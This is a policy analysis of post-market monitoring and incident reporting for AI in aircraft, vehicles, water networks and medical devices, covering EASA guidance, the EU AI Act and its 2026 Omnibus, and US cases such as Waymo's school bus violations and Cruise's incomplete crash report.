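Many data collection systems use the model's own uncertainty to trigger recording. This is sensible because a model often gives two answers similar scores when its input is unfamiliar, and calculating the uncertainty takes almost no computing power. In Objective EXP-04, EASA already asks for an indication of confidence in the output.

However, low confidence can come from either of two types of uncertainty that EASA distinguishes: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data or the ODD, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but does little to reduce aleatory uncertainty, and a single confidence value may mix the two. If a blurred dot near the horizon lowers the detector's confidence on every flight, the trigger will fill the memory with similar images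 from which engineers learn nothing new.

The more dangerous failure is one in which the model is wrong but confident. Suppose the detector overlooks a white glider against white cloud and reports an empty sky with high confidence. EASA wants the system to monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence, and to record the results. In this case the height, light and camera angle are within the ODD, an empty sky is a normal output, and the confidence is high, so the three monitors may not flag the error. The intensive care model in Bern made a similar mistake with patients who had not had a recent lactate test.

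Retraining on the recordings can further hide the errors that the trigger misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet's detector makes 1,000 errors a month, 700 with low confidence and 300 with high confidence. The trigger records 95% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 668 errors in total. After engineers retrain the model on these recordings, the low-confidence errors fall to 70 while the high-confidence errors stay at 300. The trigger now records about 70 errors, an apparent improvement of 90%. The true number has fallen by only 63%, and four-fifths of the remaining errors are high-confidence ones, which the trigger almost never records.

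The approval holder needs at least one source of recordings that does not depend on the model, such as another sensor, a pilot's report or a random sample. Training several networks and saving the frames on which they disagree catches some mistakes that one network makes confidently. But if the networks learned from the same images, and none of those images showed a white glider against cloud, they may all fail to detect one.

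### Privacy, ownership and pilots' objections

Pilots have reasons to distrust more recording. EASA's guidance suggests that applicants may need to record voice communications and even images of what users do at their workstations, for use in accident investigations. In the United States, accident investigators have asked for cockpit video since 2000, and pilots' unions have opposed it because they fear that recordings will leak or that employers and prosecutors will use them against crews.

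EASA replies in part, correctly, that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. But EASA also notes that judicial investigations exist, so pilots cannot rely on the purpose of the recording alone. The safeguards around flight data monitoring are more persuasive. Under EASA's 2025 amendments, an airline's internal compliance checks cover the procedures that protect crew identity, and EASA recommends similar protection when the airline uses the data for anything other than safety. The amendments apply two years after publication, partly because airlines may have to change their agreements with crew representatives.

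Recording to find new conditions can also be much less intrusive than recording for investigation. The traffic detector needs images from outside the aircraft but no sound from the cockpit. Time and position could identify the flight, but the aircraft can use them to calculate the angle of the sun and then discard them. This protects a pilot in a large fleet fairly well, but at a flying school with one aircraft, the approval holder may still be able to guess who was flying.

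Systems that advise crews on decisions raise a harder privacy question, because a record of how crews use them is also a record of the pilots' judgement. FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options, was a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, AVweb reports. EXP-09 covers interactions with the user as well as the system's behaviour. To explain such a system's part in a bad decision, an investigator would need to know what the crew asked, what the system suggested and which option the crew chose.

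Cameras on road vehicles film people who never agreed to be recorded. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars in internal messages. A manufacturer can blur faces and number plates before the images leave the car, but a pedestrian detector may respond differently to the blurred images. The car could run the network on the original image and send its output along with the blurred copy. The event data recorder avoids most of these problems by storing very little. EU law requires its data to be anonymous and forbids it from storing the last four digits of the vehicle identification number.

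Ownership of recorded data remains unsettled in aviation. Under Issue 02, applicants should comply with data protection law and tell users what personal data the system records. EASA left guidance on who owns the data and who may use it to Issue 03, but its announcement of the draft Issue 03 does not mention the subject. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly addresses the question by giving users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and requiring manufacturers to have a contract with the user before using the non-personal data. An avionics maker could therefore write data collection into the sales contract, but the operator's signature would not provide the collective consent from pilots that the European Cockpit Association wants.

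Liability may give manufacturers a reason to record less. Aviation professionals listed liability and privacy among the risks of AI in an EASA survey, reported in Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. If a company stores images of aircraft that its system missed, a court could use them as evidence against it. If recording were voluntary, the company that looked hardest for new conditions would take on the most legal risk. A binding version of SA-02 would reduce that disadvantage by requiring its competitors to record data too.

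## Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, EU law already requires recording and monitoring for many products. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, a role similar to that of an aviation approval holder. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

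### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires a third party to assess that product. Annex I lists the laws that regulate these products in two sections. Section A includes medical devices, lifts and toys. Section B includes aircraft, cars, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. The Act's monitoring duties apply directly only to Section A products.

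Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit. Annex III also includes safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A provider can avoid this classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

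*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model that schedules water pumps to save electricity therefore falls outside the definition unless its failure could endanger people or property.

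### The provider's monitoring system and plan

Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to collect and analyse data on a product after its release. *Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

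The word "actively" means that a provider can't just wait for complaints. This is an advantage over occurrence reporting under aviation's Part 21, which starts when somebody notices a problem. But the effort only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a small provider with a low-risk product can do much less than the maker of a surgical robot.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation before the product goes on sale. Article 72 does not require the plan to contain a metric, a threshold or an evaluation period. EASA's Objective SA-03 calls for all three, but it is non-binding guidance. For most Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the plan before release.

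### Logs and the deployer's duties

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 lists the minimum the logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use and who checked the result. For other systems, the provider largely decides which events to log.

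Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer. The provider usually holds the logs if the software runs on its servers, but may never receive them if the software runs on the deployer's computers.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The provider writes those instructions, so it has a large influence on how closely deployers monitor the system. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which at least gives the deployer a figure to compare with its own experience.

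If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

### Reporting serious incidents

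A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table below. Under Article 73, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces it, the provider must report such incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

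| Harm | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 days if the breach is widespread |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system, for example by retraining the model, in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

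*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. An event counts as a serious incident only if some harm has already occurred, which limits how early that detection can be. Providers therefore need not report a near miss or a fall in accuracy under Article 73, whereas an aviation approval holder must report a possible unsafe condition before anyone is hurt.

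### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, attributes it to delays in producing technical standards and appointing national authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards were available, or by a set date at the latest for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council kept those dates but dropped the link to standards.

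| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and deployers' duties (Articles 12, 19 and 26) for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for products in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for products in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
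| Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, because it delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and these articles are in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that Articles 72 and 73 now apply to Section A products too, a year earlier than planned. The wording supports this, since the original Act delayed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations" and the Omnibus removed that phrase.

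Even so, the two articles probably bind almost nobody yet. The postponed provisions include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, and the requirements that providers must evaluate their systems against under Article 72. The strongest reason is Article 111(2), which exempts a high-risk system from the Act if it reaches the market before the postponed rules start, unless it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 falls under this exemption. The Commission does not appear to have settled the question publicly, but on this reading the first providers with an enforceable duty to monitor will be those that release or significantly change an Annex III system on or after 2 December 2027.

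According to the recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, the exemption lets a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A frozen model first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without any monitoring under Article 72. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

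The Omnibus also weakened the planned template for monitoring plans. Under the original Article 72(3), the Commission had to adopt a binding template and a list of elements that every plan must contain. It now must publish guidance with a template, which the recitals describe as voluntary. The guidance is due three months before the first high-risk rules start, so providers preparing for December 2027 may have to write most of their plans without it.

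### Why aircraft fall outside Article 72

For AI systems in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 60a covers trials in real-world conditions. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that when the Commission adopts aviation rules about AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account".

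Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15. It includes the requirement for automatic logs in Article 12, but not the log retention periods in Articles 19 and 26, which are in Section 3, or the post-market monitoring and incident reporting duties in Chapter IX. The maker of a cockpit traffic detector therefore has no post-market monitoring duties for it under the AI Act. Its monitoring duties come only from aviation law, which for now means mainly Part 21.

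The same Omnibus treats machinery differently from aviation, which makes it hard to argue that Article 108 includes monitoring by implication. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces both amendments. The aviation amendment extends the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and again mentions only Chapter III, Section 2. The machinery amendment requires new rules that reflect Section 2 and also "Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73", so the lawmakers evidently knew how to include monitoring in a sector's own rules.

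Section 2 gives the Commission and EASA a reason to include monitoring. Article 9 requires risk management to use data from the post-market monitoring system, and Article 12 requires logs to support that system. To take these articles into account, the Commission and EASA have to decide where such data will come from in aviation, and EASA's continuous safety assessment is the obvious candidate. But they only have to take the requirements into account, not copy them, and the recitals add that the Act should not interfere with aviation's existing governance and enforcement.

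The exclusion applies to the product, not the industry. An airline's AI system for sorting job applications, for example, would be high-risk under Annex III and covered by Articles 26 and 72.

### A slow decline in a water network

The Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. Suppose a company sells a city's water utility a model that detects burst pipes from pressure and flow readings. A quick warning matters because dirty groundwater can enter a pipe that has lost pressure. According to the instructions for use, the model detects 95% of bursts within an hour. The company sells the model after 2 December 2027, so all the duties apply.

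The utility then gradually replaces iron pipes with plastic ones, which carry pressure waves differently. The network has 200 bursts per half-year (the numbers here are invented). The model misses 5% of them in the first half-year, and the miss rate rises by two percentage points in each later half-year, so the misses increase from 10 to 14, 18, 22 and 26. Somebody eventually finds every missed leak, when water reaches the street or a customer phones, and nobody gets hurt.

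Article 73 does not require a report, because no serious incident has happened. The utility cannot detect the decline from the logs required by Article 12 either, because they contain the model's alerts, while the evidence of its misses is in the utility's repair records. Under Article 26, the utility must monitor the model as the instructions describe. If the instructions do not mention comparing alerts with repairs, the utility can follow them for years without learning that the model has got worse.

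Article 72 obliges the provider to collect performance data that allow it to evaluate continuing compliance with Section 2. Article 15, which is in that section, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A provider that never obtained any repair records could hardly evaluate its system's accuracy or consistency.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system no longer conforms to the Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions", which can mean correcting, disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system. If the decline creates a risk to health or safety, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authority, even if no incident has occurred. In its answers to common questions, the AI Act Service Desk similarly expects providers to anticipate how a high-risk system will evolve and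 to address this in their risk management.

The provider's choice of comparison determines how soon it notices the decline. Suppose its plan sets an alarm at 16 misses per half-year. If the miss rate stayed at 5%, the chance of a false alarm in any half-year would be about 4%. With the decline, the alarm has about an 80% chance of going off by the end of the third half-year and almost certainly goes off by the end of the fourth. A provider that compared each half-year only with the one before would find about four more misses each time, which is well within chance. It could dismiss every increase as chance while the miss rate climbed to 13%. Article 72 does not specify which comparison to use. The logs kept under Article 12 may not help with a comparison over a longer period, because the provider and the utility may delete them after six months.

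Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, so the provider could also argue that it need not act because a detection rate of 87% is still appropriate for a system that supplements ordinary leak reports. It might then lower the figure in the instructions instead of improving the model. An authority could reject that argument, but it would have to show that 87% is inadequate without a legal threshold to rely on.

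If the company had first sold this model in November 2027, the Act would not oblige it to notice or correct the decline, unless the utility counted as a public authority and the 2030 deadline had passed. Retraining the model for plastic pipes might count as a significant design change, which would make the whole Act apply, so the transitional rule gives the provider a reason to leave a declining model unchanged.

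### Criticisms and replies

The lack of a performance threshold is the most serious weakness. Jakob Mökander and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in a 2022 article on the original proposal for the Act. They wanted lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards where providers assess themselves. No single figure could suit exam scoring, surgical robots and water networks, all of which the Act covers. This is the usual defence, but it does not explain why providers need not set their own figures, as SA-03 would require.

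Harmonised standards could fill part of the gap. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies have been writing these standards, but delays in completing them were one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. The Commission could also use its template to ask for metrics and thresholds. In the recitals, EU lawmakers defend the voluntary version on the grounds that it lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility will make it harder for authorities to compare providers' plans or identify what a weak plan has left out.

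Article 72 also depends heavily on data from deployers. It covers data "which may be provided by deployers or which may be collected through other sources", but this does not oblige a utility to hand over its repair records. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider only "where relevant", and a deployer that has not noticed a problem has little to report. The provider can solve much of this itself. It can include a monthly comparison of alerts and repairs in the instructions, which the deployer must follow when monitoring the system, and it can make sharing the results a condition of sale. A large provider can insist on such terms more easily than a small company selling to its only big customer.

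Manufacturers object that the Act duplicates the rules they already follow. Lawmakers answer that it complements product law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. They have also made several concessions. Article 72(4) lets the maker of a medical device add the Act's monitoring to its existing plan if this achieves "an equivalent level of protection". Article 73 requires the maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

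The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties for Section A products where sector law protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include logging and corrective action, but not those in Articles 26, 72 or 73. A device maker could therefore be excused from parts of the Act's accuracy requirements but still have to monitor its product under Article 72.

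## What incident reports have revealed about road vehicles and medical devices

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report an incident only after some harm has occurred, and this duty is too new to have produced a record. In the United States, however, driverless taxis and AI-enabled medical devices have been in wide use for years, and companies already have to report certain incidents involving them. The usefulness of any incident-reporting system is limited by the range of failures that trigger a report.

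### Crash reports in the United States

US authorities do not approve a car design before it goes on sale. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. NHTSA therefore relies heavily on reports of problems on the road. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

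The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
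| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Companies must also file a monthly report on crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be an unverified allegation or a news story. A company that fails to report truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

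The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits nothing, nobody has to report the incident. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it hears of them, but in a 2026 notice it called crash reports "a primary source of information" on potential defects.

The reports are also hard to use as statistics. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so the maker may never learn of a crash, and that a company with better data links may report more crashes because it learns of more. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so a rise in crashes could reflect a larger fleet, and comparing crash rates requires mileage data from another source. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential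 the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. Outsiders would need this information to tell whether failures had followed an update or a new condition.

### Reporting duties in UN and EU rules

Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations approve vehicles before sale, so incident reports go to an authority that has already seen the safety evidence. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, manage safety gaps they discover after vehicles are registered, and update the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents, such as collisions, to the authority.

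EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, is more detailed than the US order. The manufacturer must report without delay any critical occurrence, broadly a collision with an injury, significant damage or an airbag deployment. It has a month to report certain other occurrences that it needs to remedy. It must also send the authority a yearly report showing that performance in service is consistent with the assessment before release. That comparison could reveal drift without a crash, which the US order cannot do. But the manufacturer makes the comparison itself, and the regulation sets no statistical test for it.

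Most of the cases that outsiders can examine in detail are American, because the EU's reports go to authorities rather than the public. The monitoring and reporting duties in the UN's June 2026 regulation on driverless vehicles are also too recent to have produced any evidence.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The older feature had not caused this problem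 until a change elsewhere in the software altered its inputs, much as an upgrade to mammography equipment disrupted the screening AI described earlier.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo later identified this as the first known event of its kind. A news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus on the same day, close to children getting off. This may have been the same event.

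NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's self-driving cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. According to School Transportation News, the city's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. In *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that bus drivers had not reported anything about Waymo. The district found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted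 it to review its video. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road.

Waymo reports no collision from this behaviour, so the Standing General Order did not require it to report any of these events. Through the company's own monitoring, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and they found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. The last update came eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles of driving, after the first known event. The formal recall came on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had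 the new software.

### Whether the fix held

In its November letter, the school district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the latest of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update. All five could therefore have involved cars that still had the old software, which weakens them as evidence that the update failed.

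That explanation cannot account for later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the district's total to 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, examined the January event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly, then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The recalled software fault therefore does not explain this event, although it had caused the same dangerous behavior before. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. There were already signs of more than one cause, since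 Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled fault, whereas the district had recorded 19 violations.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,895.

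The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were two incidents a week for ten school weeks before the fix and 0.8 a week for thirty school weeks after it. The fix would have cut the rate by 60%, yet 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. The evidence indicates that the fix did not stop the violations during the first two months, but the public cannot tell how much it reduced them.

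Pickford compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, about 98% of whom did not get a second ticket after the district ticketed them in the first semester. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). One would expect this of fixed software, since a ticket can't change it the way it can change a person's habits. The comparison is still unfair to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, and the fleet meets far more school buses than any resident does. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered. NHTSA requested that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but it does not appear to be public.

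### What Cruise left out

The crash that ended driverless service at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was much easier to detect through the reporting system. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

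The first collision might have been hard for any driver to avoid. The dragging was the more important failure for a regulator, because it came from the car's own decision to move. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* and NHTSA's *Consent Order* describe what Cruise disclosed:

- **3 October, morning:** On a video call with NHTSA, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical problems.
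- **3 October, afternoon:** Cruise filed the report that was then due within one day. The form asked for events before, during and after the crash, but the narrative left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day.
- **11 October:** The ten-day report also left out the dragging.
- **3 November:** An updated report mentioned it for the first time.

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, according to a statement quoted by SFist (2024). From the written reports alone, it would have known only of an unlucky collision. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and later a criminal fine of $500,000, and admitted submitting a false report. When it reviewed its older reports, it found four more that lacked necessary detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

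California had meanwhile withdrawn Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars about a month after the crash (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The regulator learned of the crash within a day because Cruise had to report it, but the company's description concealed what kind of failure it was. The 2025 amendment allows five days for such a report and still relies on the company's own account.

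The settlement required Cruise to report much more than crashes. Every 90 days, the company had to give NHTSA its mileage by postal code, software updates, safety metrics and known traffic violations, including those without a citation. It also had to disclose any benchmarks that would make it reduce operations. These requirements resemble EASA's Objective SA-03, which also involves metrics and thresholds, and they would have covered a car that illegally passed a school bus. NHTSA obtained these terms from one company as part of a penalty, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service less than three months later.

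### Adverse events in medical devices

US reporting rules for medical devices are broader. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, and most of the devices had none. This could mean that those devices worked well, that hardly anyone used them, or that nobody recognised their errors, and the database gives no way to tell which. Babic and colleagues concluded that MAUDE is poorly suited to problems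 such as covariate shift and concept drift, because it collects discrete events and drift is a change across many cases.

Even when an incident is reported, the report may not show whether the AI was involved. In a 2024 study of 429 reports on AI-enabled devices, Jessica Handley and colleagues judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

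An earlier study by David Lyell and colleagues, *More than algorithms* (2023), found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of 266 events. This fits the mammography evidence, but staff are more likely to report an unusable image than a barely visible change. The 82% therefore describes the problems people noticed and reported, which were not necessarily the most common.

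### Why drift rarely produces a report

Incident reports work best for events that are harmful, visible and easy to attribute to the product. The following cases differ in all three respects.

| Case | Harm | Visibility | Link to the product | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Serious injury | Obvious | Clear on video | Crash report and video |
| Waymo car strikes a child, January 2026 | Injury | Obvious | Clear that a Waymo car was involved | Crash report |
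| Waymo cars pass school buses | None | On camera, if someone looks | Clear on video | Company monitoring, news media, bus cameras |
| Screening AI recalls three times as many women after an equipment upgrade | Mostly extra tests and worry | Only in the totals | Requires a comparison over time | Measured recall rates |

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a report under the Standing General Order prompted the investigation into that collision. News coverage prompted the school bus investigation. The problem with the mammography AI would have been harder still to catch, because no single woman's recall was evidence of a problem. Radiologists expect some false alarms, and a patient cannot know that an older version of the equipment would have spared her the extra test.

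Even when drift does cause harm, few of the extra errors reach a database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic AI examines 50,000 patients with a disease each year and misses 2% of them, or 1,000. If one miss in a hundred leads to a report, the manufacturer receives about ten reports a year. If the miss rate then rises to 3%, 500 more patients a year go undiagnosed, but the expected number of reports rises only to 15. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more reports a year would give a false alarm in about 5% of years when the miss rate was still 2%, and would detect the increase in its first year only 43% of the time. Directly checking the AI's results for about 1,400 patients known to have the disease would detect it 80% of the time.

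The manufacturer would also have to rule out other explanations. A 50% increase in sales would produce the same rise in reports, as could a news story that made doctors more alert. The FDA warns that MAUDE data alone cannot establish how often events occur or whether their rate has changed.

### The FDA asks how to measure performance

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure how well AI-enabled devices perform in real use. It noted that changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and user behaviour can worsen a device's performance after release. It asked which metrics to use, where to get the data, what should trigger a closer look and how to respond. It particularly wanted methods that hospitals and manufacturers already used at scale, rather than methods that had only been proposed.

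These questions cover much the same topics as SA-03, and by asking them the FDA in effect acknowledged that adverse-event reports are not enough. But the FDA stated that the request set out no proposed or final expectations. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and no general, binding duty to measure drift appears to have followed. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA had already encouraged manufacturers to describe a monitoring plan when they apply. A manufacturer can also commit to monitoring in a predetermined change control plan.

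Manufacturers can reasonably object to a stricter duty because, like avionics makers, they depend on their customers for data. The correct diagnosis is in the hospital's records, but a small hospital may not have the staff to compare those records with the AI's output, and more incident reports would not solve that problem.

### Do recalls show that the system works?

Defenders of the current system can point to the Waymo recall as a success. The company found the fault itself, corrected every car within eight weeks of the first known event and reported no injuries. Conventional recalls rely on owners to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around school hours.

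The speed of the repair is an advantage, but it came from Waymo's monitoring and its ownership of the whole fleet, not from mandatory reports. The outside check came from cameras that the school district had installed to catch human drivers. Without that footage, NHTSA would have had much less evidence that the violations continued after the update. Cameras like these do not record most of the mistakes a driverless car can make, such as cutting off a cyclist who brakes in time.

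Waymo's record on its other recalls is mixed. In June 2026 it decided on a recall over its cars' behaviour around freeway construction zones. As a precaution, it had already restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, nine days after starting the software update, according to the recall filing (NHTSA, 2026). But in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

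Another recall, over flooded roads, covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022 (NHTSA, 2026). If the weakness was present from the start, as those dates suggest, it remained for four years until Waymo changed its operations in April 2026. That would be a gap in the original evidence rather than drift, and it was found late because flooded roads are rare.

Medical recalls also tend to reveal faults that are unlikely to be drift. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that 60 of about 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early probably existed at approval. The small number of later recalls offers little reassurance, because for most of the devices there is no public evidence that anyone measured error rates throughout.

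## When retraining requires a new approval

The maker of a learned component usually fixes a fault by retraining the model. Suppose pilots report that the traffic detector has missed aircraft flying over snow. The avionics maker adds thousands of snow images to the training set and trains the network again. The code, architecture and purpose stay the same, but nearly every weight changes. The approval holder then has to decide whether the retrained detector is still the approved product.

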